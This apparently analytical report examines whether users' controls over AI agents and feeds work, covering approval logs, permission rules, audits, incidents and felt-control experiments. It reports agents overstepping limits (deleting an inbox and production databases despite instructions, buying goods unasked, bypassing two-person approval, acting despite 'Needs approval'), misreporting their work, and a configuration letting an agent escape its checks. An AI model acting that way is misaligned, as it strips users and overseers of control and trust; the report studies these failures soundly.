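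The case that people approve without reading therefore rests mainly on experiments such as Anthropic's with 1,053 testers, and the 97 per cent adds little to it. To settle the matter from logs, a company would need independent judges to assess a random sample of both approved and refused actions. Ideally, users would also say afterwards which actions they had wanted. If only 1 in 1,000 actions was bad, the judges would have to examine about 100,000 prompts to find 100 bad actions. They could reduce the work by sampling risky-looking actions more heavily and correcting for the uneven sampling.

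*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests planting harmful requests, which would measure the catch rate with less effort. It would also help to look at two things products can already log, which are how long each prompt stayed on the screen before the user answered and how often users undid an action soon after approving it. Someone who answers a long command in half a second can't have read it. Neither measure is conclusive alone, because a familiar command needs little reading and people can't undo a mistake they never notice.

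### Rules that remove the prompts

Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped seeing the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to deleting them) run without a prompt. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

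Most of these rules were much broader than they looked. About 5 per cent of users allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed any command that started a general-purpose programming tool such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" concerns a single script, while a rule that permits "python" approves every future one. Users therefore approve scripts before seeing them, which is the timing problem that Solove found in consent to data use.

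Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, but that figure combines people who turned off every check with people who were tired of approving the same harmless command. Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed, but someone who starts ten sessions a day counts ten times as much in that figure as someone who starts one.

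OpenAI's staff behave similarly. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority allowed all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with its checks switched off, so the agent could have used it to escape its restrictions. Because these people work for the company that makes the product, ignorance of AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. More likely, they found the prompts irritating and chose the quickest way to get rid of them.

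Users wanted fewer interruptions and got them, so in one sense they exercised control successfully. That may be a sensible choice for someone who works on files that are easy to restore. But the logs don't show whether the person who allowed "python" understood how much else they had allowed. When Claude Code's automated reviewer is on, it sets aside such broad rules so that it can check the commands. This probably protects many users from their own settings, but it also means that a rule someone wrote no longer works as it did before.

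Some users turn off approval prompts for only some of their work. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use the automated reviewer. Kai Zhou of Nuro uses it for all his coding, often with three or four sessions in parallel, but switches to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' code. Chad Kunsman of Gusto checks each action himself when a session touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people.

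Anthropic published these interviews to promote the feature, so they can't show how common such habits are. But the habits they describe are close to the arrangement the experimental results supported, in which people save their attention for actions that are hard to reverse or affect someone else.

### Harm in sessions already under suspicion

Anthropic has also compared the harm that occurred under manual approval and automated review. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, meant a score of 7 or more out of 10. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred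 in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurred across all sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. Anthropic's percentages would then give 63 manual and 72 automated sessions with serious harm. Automated review would have a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but a slightly higher rate overall. If the safety systems had instead flagged more manual sessions than automated ones, automated review's real advantage would be larger than the published one.

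The flagging rates could easily differ. For instance, a safety system that reacts to attempted destruction might flag a session in which the automated reviewer had blocked a dangerous command. Each such session would lower the percentage for automated review because it would contain no harm. Anthropic does not say what triggers a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

The two groups of sessions probably also differed from the start, because automated review was still opt-in. If many people worked like Kunsman, who switches to manual checks when a mistake could be catastrophic, the manual group would contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. It would then have more accidents even if their checking was excellent, much as an intensive care unit has more deaths than other wards.

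The figures show that serious, unrequested harm does get past manual approval in real use, which an approval rate cannot establish. But they are weak evidence for how much safer automated review is. When Anthropic changed the default in August, it could have learned more by switching a random half of users a few weeks before the rest and grading a random sample of sessions from both halves, whether or not they had been flagged.

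### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People can supervise an agent by approving its actions beforehand or by interrupting it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that both habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20 per cent of their sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions.

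Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each of the agent's steps to watching it and intervening. The data fit that account and are evidence against the simplest alternative, that people just stop paying attention. But other explanations also fit. Users have little reason to interrupt an agent that keeps pausing for approval, so interruptions should rise once the prompts are gone, even if users are no more watchful. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, who may have differed from other users from the start.

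Users also interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent goes wrong.

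Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models seem to supervise simple work more closely than difficult work. A model classified 87 per cent of agent actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes applied that label to actions with no human involvement. Some decline in supervision is natural because long tasks have more steps to supervise, but they also give an early mistake more time to affect later steps.

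*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their agent logs. Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They objected much more often after the agent had finished, and in about 46 per cent of turns the next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Only about 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects.

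The two sets of logs differ in how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In Baumann's logs, it asked in about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The difference matters because a user with several sessions open depends on the agent to say when it is unsure. Anthropic's account of an agent that limits its own autonomy does not fit Baumann's logs, though the people who published those logs are early adopters working on public code and may not represent all users.

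These objections show that programmers look at results and change them, which is effective control over at least part of the work, but they don't show that programmers catch most of the flaws. Users objected about equally often whether the agent had written some of the saved code or practically all of it. Yet an automatic scan found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written practically all the code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a similar rate of objections evidently doesn't guarantee that users catch flaws equally well.

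In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what users objected to in 20,574 sessions, which include an earlier portion of Baumann's data. They identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 per cent of the episodes, misreported its own work in 23 per cent and gone beyond the task in 10 per cent. An episode could have more than one label. About nine in ten episodes led only to lost effort and trust, with no irreversible damage.

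That last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers counted a failure only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. They left out errors that nobody noticed and errors that developers fixed without comment, so their data cannot show what share of errors developers caught. If serious damage is harder to notice than a broken instruction, these records will underrepresent it.

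### What other companies have published

Other companies' figures support the general picture but don't allow a proper comparison. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The remaining 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but the automated reviewer allowed 713 and refused 7. After four of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, which left only three questions for the user. A user can easily read that few with care, but this helps only if they are the right questions to put to the user.

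*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the automated reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks and that about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption. OpenAI counts interruptions per action, Cursor per chat and Anthropic per turn, so these numbers can't be used to rank the products. Tang's data include only 366 identified sessions from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and 39 from Google's Gemini command-line agent, far too few to compare.

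*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10 per cent of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Watching an agent and stepping in when necessary is a reasonable way to oversee one session, but a user with three sessions running can watch each for a third of the time at best. The paper does not report how often Codex users approve actions.

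### Settings for feeds and personal data

The large platforms have published little about how many people open or change their feed and personalisation settings, although they could easily count them. There is no public figure for 2025 or 2026 on these settings, or on the switches that keep conversations out of AI training, as detailed as Anthropic's for Claude Code. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions covered only accounts that had agreed to the use of their conversations in AI training, and the company does not report what share of all accounts had agreed.

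Take-up figures would need to be interpreted as carefully as approval rates. Suppose that out of 1,000 users of a feed, 100 open the settings page and 40 change something. The company could truthfully report that 4 per cent of users changed a setting, or that 40 per cent of those who opened the page did. Readers couldn't tell from either figure how many of the other 960 were happy with the default and how many didn't know they had a choice. The company could find out by showing the choice to a random group of users and requiring an answer. If half of them picked something other than the default, the 4 per cent figure would reflect how hard the setting was to find more than what people wanted.

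Half of Claude Code's command-line users wrote a rule, which shows that people do sometimes change their settings. They had a strong incentive, because each prompt stopped their work and a rule removed it permanently. Users of a feed lack this incentive because the feed never makes them wait, and anyone who dislikes it has to look for a remedy.

### Apple's app-tracking prompt

Apple made a change in April 2021 that resembled such a test. Until then, an iPhone gave apps an advertising identifier, a code that let companies link one person's activity across apps. Owners could withhold it with a switch in the phone's settings, but only a minority did. Apple then reversed the default. Before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites, an app must now show a standard box with the choices "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and it gets the identifier only if the user allows it.

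Estimates from mobile analytics firms have mostly put the share of users who allow tracking when shown Apple's permission prompt between about a quarter and a little under half, depending on which apps and users they count. Neither a high refusal rate nor a high approval rate proves that people paid attention to the choice. The effect on companies is stronger evidence that the choice mattered. Users' answers changed what advertisers could learn and what they would pay for, and in February 2022 Meta told investors to expect Apple's change to reduce its revenue that year by around $10 billion.

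The old switch had withheld the same identifier, so enforcement alone cannot explain the difference. Apple showed the question to people who would never have looked for the setting, and allowed tracking only if they said yes. Users could also answer from what they already knew. Whether someone wants to be tracked from app to app hardly depends on technical details, whereas judging a shell command depends almost entirely on them. Users also answered once for as long as they used the app, rather than 200 times a day.

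iPhone owners also lost little by refusing tracking, because Apple forbids apps to withhold features from people who decline. A weather app, for example, must still show them the forecast. When Claude Code's users refuse a command the agent proposes, they hold up the work they asked for. This difference may explain much of why iPhone owners mostly refuse and Claude Code's users almost always approve.

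Apple also controlled the system that other companies' apps had to run on, as few makers of AI products do, so it could impose a choice that cost those companies money. A social media company that asked the same question about its own feed would risk its own revenue. Apple was not neutral, however, because it sells advertising itself. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined it €150 million over how it had implemented the prompt, partly because users could refuse tracking in one step but often had to confirm their consent twice. When a user refused, the phone could withhold the identifier but could not stop every attempt to recognise the device by other means.

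Some choices about agents could work the same way. Before her agent first opens a travel site, the Lisbon traveller's browser could ask whether the agent may give her passport number to sites she has not approved, and block the number wherever she says no. She already knows her answer, and most hotel searches would still work without the number.

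## Audits and incident reports: whether a control does what it says

A browser prompt asking whether an agent may share a passport number is useful only if answering "no" stops the agent from sharing it. Usage logs can't establish that, because they record only what the user clicked. An auditor can test this by choosing a setting, giving the system a task that would violate that setting, and watching what the system does.

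### From the setting to the action

A user's choice takes effect in three steps. She selects an option, the product turns it into a rule that software can apply, and something enforces the rule when the agent is about to act. Each step can fail even if the other two work.

- **Selection**: the product may not offer the choice she wants. A built-in rule that allows passport numbers only on recognised airlines' sites suits neither a traveller who books through a small specialist agency nor one who never wants to share the number.
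- **Derivation**: the product may turn her choice into the wrong rule. If it takes "never send my passport number" to cover only email, the agent can still type the number into a hotel's booking form.
- **Enforcement**: the rule may be right but not hold. A model that checks each action may misjudge one, or the agent may reach the same site by a route the rule doesn't cover.

The passport example comes from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which follows this chain through five commercial agents and 21 permission systems proposed by researchers. Twelve of the proposals tried to reduce users' work, often by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the task. Eleven expressed rules in a formal notation, and twelve enforced them with conventional software or by asking the user, without leaving the decision to a model. No proposal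 did all three. These aims conflict because a rule in ordinary language is easy to write but usually needs a model to interpret it, and few users could write a formal rule. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in May and June 2026, using new accounts and giving the agents access to a test Gmail account or a folder. They asked for the same simple tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each setting. Then they withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

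They found that the products mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could not inspect or fully control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode worked in a remote browser for which users could set no permission policy, and it opened Gmail there without the permission that chat mode required. A user who had restricted the Gmail app would still have left the agent able to reach Gmail through the browser.

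Agent mode had other protections. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, users could take over the browser to type a password, stop a suspicious task and clear the browser's data afterwards. OpenAI also advised against vague requests, such as asking the agent to check their email and handle everything. These protections depend on the user being careful or watching, so they can't replace a rule that holds while the user is away.

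Claude's chat version let users set each kind of action to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". In the most troubling result, Claude created an email draft without asking, even with "Needs approval" selected. In the browser's log, the request carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request.

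Creating a draft is a mild example, because the user had asked for one and nothing leaves the mailbox. But "Needs approval" implies that the user will be prompted, and no other setting would have prevented the action from happening without a prompt, except blocking it altogether. The user can't tell from the label that a model may classify the action as already approved.

Users also could not always withdraw an agent's access. When a user reopened an old session in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a user's computer, the agent still had its permission to read or delete files in a folder. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke the permission inside the app. They also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found cases where the options for revoking access were missing or deceptive.

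These walkthroughs used few tasks and were done without access to the products' internal code, so they can't show how often "Needs approval" fails. But one repeatable exception is enough to show that the setting does not guarantee an approval prompt.

### What has changed since the audit

At first, ChatGPT Work, the successor to agent mode, could not log in to websites or let the user take over, as one user complained in the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*. In August, Work's browser became able to use signed-in sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI told users that they control which sites Work can access and that it will always ask before consequential actions, such as completing a reservation. These assurances would close the gap that Michael and Roesner found, but only if Work recognises which actions are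 consequential.

By contrast, ChatGPT can now act through connected apps with fewer prompts. Users can approve actions in advance, and the default setting is "Allow low-risk actions". In September, OpenAI extended this default to new connections to health data, which ChatGPT can now use when relevant without asking each time.

Anthropic's instructions for administrators show that its connectors, which link Claude to outside services, still had the same three settings in August. An organisation can also block an action for all its members, who can't override the block. In July, the developer Hartherz (2026), in *Claude*, warned colleagues that "Needs approval" amounts to permission when the automatic mode is on. A user could therefore change what one setting does by changing another.

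A newer design, for using Claude in shared channels, makes it clearer which kind of checking the user is choosing. Claude asks before it first uses a person's connectors, and Anthropic explains that "Allow" starts the work in automatic mode, while "Allow with review" is a separate option. A single click may still cover a whole task.

The strongest new control is for payments. In November, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for "dots", its always-on agents, according to its release notes, *Notes de la versió* (2026). Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the purchase with her face or fingerprint. The agent never sees the real card details. This is an enforced limit, because an agent that wrongly concludes she has consented still can't supply her face or fingerprint.

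Wallet would stop a hotel booking she hadn't approved, but she could still approve one with the wrong dates. It may also make no difference if the agent is signed in to a travel site that already stores her card. At launch, it was available only to some US subscribers.

### Sorting tools under a user's rule

When a user tells an agent to "never delete anything", the product has to work out which actions count as deletion. In an experiment with 113 people, Yan fixed this in advance, so mistakes in classifying actions could not affect the results. A separate test in the same paper examined the classification.

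Agents act through tools, which are operations that a service offers, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Yan had a language model read each tool's name, description and required inputs, then label its consequences. Three people independently labelled 120 tools for comparison, including many that were ambiguous or high-stakes. Yan then simulated a user who chose "never" for each category of action.

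The model failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. When Yan sent doubtful cases to the user, the share that escaped review fell to 11 per cent, but unnecessary prompts rose to 7 per cent. The improvement was small because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

A catch rate of 86 per cent would be excellent for a tired person answering prompts, but it falls short of "never". If an agent has ten tools that can delete things and the errors are independent, the chance that the rule misses at least one tool is 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78 per cent. Yan's software also stores each tool's label, so the rule will keep missing the same tool until someone corrects its label. Because the labels are stored, however, a maker could check them before release.

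Labels could still differ from one installation to another. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. The model labelled ten clear tools consistently. Because the test favoured hard cases, the model might make fewer mistakes with an ordinary set of tools. It might make more if someone deliberately wrote a misleading description, which Yan did not test. Yan concludes that the sorter is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

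A product can avoid the sorting problem for some rules. If the traveller's email provider gives the agent read-only access, the provider's server will reject every deletion, whatever the tool is called. This works for "never delete my email" but not for "never send anything embarrassing", because checking that rule requires judging the message.

### Feed controls

When someone clicks "Not interested" under a video in their feed, the platform decides whether they mean that video, its channel or its whole subject.

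The best-known audit is *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy group. They recruited 22,722 volunteers, who used a browser extension that recorded more than 500 million YouTube recommendations. The extension also added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, which determined whether clicking the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. People then judged whether some of the later recommendations resembled the rejected videos, and a model trained on about 40,000 of these judgements assessed the rest.

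| Feedback sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

A person who would otherwise have seen 100 similar videos would still see 89 after clicking "Not interested". YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. If so, part of the poor result comes from a rule that is narrower than users assume rather than from a malfunction, but users still don't get what they thought they had asked for.

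Liu, Wu and Resnick reached a much more favourable result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, first released in 2023. They programmed automated accounts to watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video.

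The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. The automated accounts did nothing but reject the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally, so their viewing could outweigh their clicks on the button. The button seems to work for someone who uses it persistently and gives the system no contrary signals, which few real users would do. In Liu's accompanying survey of 300 US adult YouTube users, 44 per cent did not know the button existed.

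Such figures also go out of date. In 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of TikTok's recommendations with automated accounts and found that the results often held only for a short time. Mozilla's percentages describe YouTube in 2022 and may no longer be accurate.

As EU law requires, Facebook and Instagram let European users choose a feed that is not based on profiling, but the apps returned to the recommended feed when users closed them or moved to another section. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice in place.

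A month earlier, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several partner organisations had published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which used test accounts to check 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that 8 worked as described, 9 worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta rejected the findings. Some of the partners campaign against the company, and many of the tools are automatic protections that no user selects. The report rated the tools in three grades, so it has no effect size to compare with Mozilla's.

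### Incidents in which the agent went too far

An audit can test for failures that someone thought to look for. Incidents reveal others, many of which happen because an instruction is not an enforced limit. An agent reads its instructions as text, alongside the task, the emails it opens and its own notes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent weighs a typed prohibition against other requests.

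Summer Yue's only control over her agent was a typed instruction to wait, which the agent lost before deleting her email. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide to the agent's software, explains that the instruction existed only in the conversation. Saving it to one of the agent's memory files would have made it last longer, but the agent could still have failed to follow it.

Yue noticed the problem quickly. In the screenshot Willison describes, she asks the agent what it is doing, and a minute later she first tells it to stop. The agent was running commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". None of her messages halted it, so her best chance to prevent the loss was before the task began, when she could have given the agent permission to read her mail but not delete it. She later called her reliance on a successful trial with a small inbox a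 "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

Accounts of the damage differ. The heading of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states that the agent reportedly "tried to delete" emails, while the OECD entry states that hundreds were lost. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200, and Ahmed quotes a conference speaker who said the whole inbox was gone. The posts that Willison reproduces give no number. One visible command refers to trashing the messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the inbox's owner may have been able to recover some.

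In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31 without asking him. OpenAI had promised that Operator would ask for approval before making a purchase, and the company acknowledged that it should have done so. But the approval prompt appeared only if the agent stopped to ask, so the safeguard presented to users was in effect an instruction to the agent. Fowler learned of the purchase after the charge, too late to refuse it. Wallet's fingerprint check would address this kind of failure, at least where the payment has to go through Wallet.

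The third case involved Replit's programming agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, repeatedly told the agent to make no changes during a freeze, but it deleted his company's production database. Lemkin later wrote that the product had no way to enforce a freeze. He found out about the deletion only after it was complete, and the agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between test and production databases and a mode in which the agent could only plan. The system enforces both limits, and either could have prevented the loss.

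Enforced limits also fail when someone sets them too broadly. Wang and colleagues report that at the software company PocketOS, a coding agent in Cursor used an access key meant for managing web domains. The key also allowed deletion of production data, and the agent erased the database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. The last real opportunity to prevent this was when someone created the key, and that person may not have known what it allowed.

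Amazon had a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. In December 2025, its agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the rule and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. That may well be correct, but it means that the limits on the agent depended on the engineer's permissions.

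### Why incident reports cannot give rates

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, with some incidents in more than one. They use all five of these cases as examples.

| Case | Control that failed | Category | Incidents in the category (of 695) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Typed instruction, then typed stop commands | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 |
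| Fowler's eggs | Prompt that depended on the agent asking | Boundary violation | 261 |
| Lemkin's database | Typed freeze | Insufficient control | 81 |
| PocketOS | Access key with too much power | No timely intervention | 60 |
| Kiro | Two-person approval, bypassed through inherited access | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 |

Of the 60 incidents with no time to intervene, 54 involved agents that were leading the work themselves. This fits the idea that a stop button becomes less useful as an agent does more between a user's checks. It isn't proof, because the incidents with highly autonomous agents are also mostly more recent, and the products differ in other ways.

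*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) bases a second taxonomy on users' complaints. It found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 Reddit posts. In 13 per cent, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. In 11.5 per cent, it had departed from the expected course of work, sometimes after the user had approved a plan. Reviewing a plan is of little use if the agent can then depart from it. In another 4.2 per cent, the agent had taken a consequential step without asking.

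These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to ignore an instruction. Calculating that would require dividing the number of failures by the number of times a failure could have happened, and neither database nor forum supplies the second number. If one agent has a million users and ten deleted inboxes, while another has ten thousand users and one deleted inbox, the first has ten times as many incidents but a tenth of the rate per user.

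The count of failures is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both. If the databases had collected their cases independently, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 ÷ 6), but together they had recorded only 30. The databases probably rely on many of the same news stories, which would make the true total higher than 53. This estimate covers only incidents that somebody made public.

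Failures that people report also differ from those they experience. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced agent users realistic scenarios of failures and asked which had happened to them. The number of people who had experienced a failure was almost uncorrelated with how often it appeared on Reddit (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only 14 to 17 people judged each failure, so the comparison is rough. But 13 of 16 had experienced excessive flattery from an agent, and nobody had mentioned it before seeing the scenario. Participants also rated more severe failures as harder to notice, which suggests that public reports may miss some of the worst.

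The databases also don't show which controls prevent harm. According to Wang and colleagues, neither records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. The databases contain even less about successful interventions, because a user who stops an agent in time rarely has an incident to report.

Companies could measure much of this directly. To test a stop button, for example, a company could press it at random moments in 1,000 trial runs and count the actions the agent takes afterwards. If the agent stopped promptly every time, the true failure rate under those conditions would probably be below 0.3 per cent. The trials would have to include commands sent from a phone and very large inboxes, because Yue's agent had worked perfectly on a small one.

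## Surveys, interviews and experiments on how much control people think they have

Felt control is a person's sense that they can influence what a system does. Summer Yue had some reason to feel in control of her agent before it began deleting email, since the same routine had worked on a small inbox. The Lisbon traveller's sense of control is accurate when she trusts a card limit that her bank enforces, but mistaken when she trusts a "Needs approval" setting that lets some actions through without her approval. Researchers study felt control by asking people how much control they think they have, or by watching how people behave when they believe they have more.

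### Feed settings that did nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave Twitter users a "popularity" slider for their feeds. One version filtered posts by popularity, while another picked them at random. People were more satisfied with a slider than without one, whether or not it worked, and the random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When unexpected posts appeared, people readily explained why the posts still fitted their setting, or blamed themselves, which can let a broken control last a long time.

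A later attempt to repeat the result found a much smaller effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, tested 762 adults from a random sample of US households. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a working slider, some had one with random effects, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The rest had no control and saw the posts either in time order or shuffled. Satisfaction differed by at most about 0.13 of a point on a seven-point scale between any two of the five groups.

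Only about three in ten people used the control on their screen, which lowered the average difference. Even if those people accounted for the whole difference, each would have gained about 0.4 of a point. Using the random slider raised the estimated chance that someone felt in control from 8 to 12 per cent.

Hsu and colleagues also tested why a useless control might please people. Satisfaction was slightly higher only among people who used a slider, whether or not it worked, perhaps because they expected it to improve the feed. The swap button did not raise satisfaction, which suggests that clicking is not satisfying in itself. People who had a slider but never touched it were no happier either, so simply having a control available did not seem to help. The researchers did not ask about expectations, because asking can change them, so the explanation based on expectations is an inference.

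The 2018 effect may not have been purely a placebo, because that feed showed ten posts at a time and moving even a random slider brought up posts that people could not otherwise have seen. In the later experiment, participants could scroll to see more posts. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users copied more of the original design and again found almost no difference in satisfaction.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) had already questioned a broader version of the idea, that merely choosing between identical options, such as lottery tickets, makes people feel more likely to win. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, choice rarely had this effect unless it really did improve people's chances. The newer evidence therefore suggests that a button or a choice doesn't give people a false sense of control just by being there. The greater risk comes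 from a label or a company's assurance that leads users to expect something the control doesn't do. For example, Hsu and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which some Facebook users believed that opting out of personalised ads also stopped the company from tracking them.

### What people do when they feel in control

A feeling of control matters more if it changes people's behaviour. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein tested whether it leads people to disclose more about themselves. They asked 132 students 40 questions about their lives, supposedly for a new campus networking site. They told one group that the site would publish every profile and the other that it would publish a random half, which reduced both the students' control over publication and their risk of exposure.

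Students who were certain that their profiles would be published had more control, and they answered 81 per cent of the intrusive questions. The other students answered 62 per cent, but the site would have published only half of their profiles. It would therefore have exposed answers to 81 per cent of the intrusive questions put to the group with more control, compared with about 31 per cent for the other group.

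Some students may have seen less point in answering questions for a profile that might never appear. But the second group wrote just as much in reply to open-ended questions, which is evidence against this explanation, though it doesn't rule it out. In another experiment, with 200 students, the researchers also varied who could see the profile. Students worried more about a profile that only other students might see than about one that both students and teaching staff would certainly see.

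The last of the three experiments is the closest to an AI product's permission settings. Researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use, and said they intended to publish the anonymous answers. In one group, answering a question counted as permission to publish. Another group could tick a single box to release all their answers, and a third had a separate box beside each question. Students with one box released about 25 percentage points more of the answers than those with no box, and students with separate boxes released about 36 points more than those with no box. In a fourth group, everyone also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which made them easier to identify.

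Students could already withhold an answer by skipping the question, so the boxes mostly made that control more visible. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for judging whether the students revealed too much. Someone who can hold back one embarrassing answer may sensibly release the other nine. The participants were students, some of whom received snacks for taking part, and the experiments predate AI agents by more than a decade. Still, a company that splits one email permission into ten cannot assume its users will share less.

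Felt control can also lead to better decisions. People often reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. In three studies with rewards for accuracy, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. The paper reports that participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and that they performed better as a result. This was true even when they could make only very limited changes, which suggests that they wanted some control but didn't need much.

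Their better results do not show that they made good changes. Suppose an algorithm's forecast is 15 points off and a user may move it by at most 2. She can remove only 2 points of the error, and she makes the forecast worse if she moves it the wrong way. If her own forecast would have been further off, she benefits mainly from using the algorithm. Letting people make small changes might also persuade them to accept a bad algorithm, or an agent whose plan they can reword but cannot properly check.

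### The same feeling under three designs

Yan's experiment measured both how much control people felt they had and how much overreach they blocked. After the simulated day, participants rated their control, effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the assistant. They reported high control whether they had approved every action, shared the job with an automated reviewer or written their own rules, although those who wrote rules had blocked the least overreach. None of the five ratings differed reliably between the rules group and either of the other groups.

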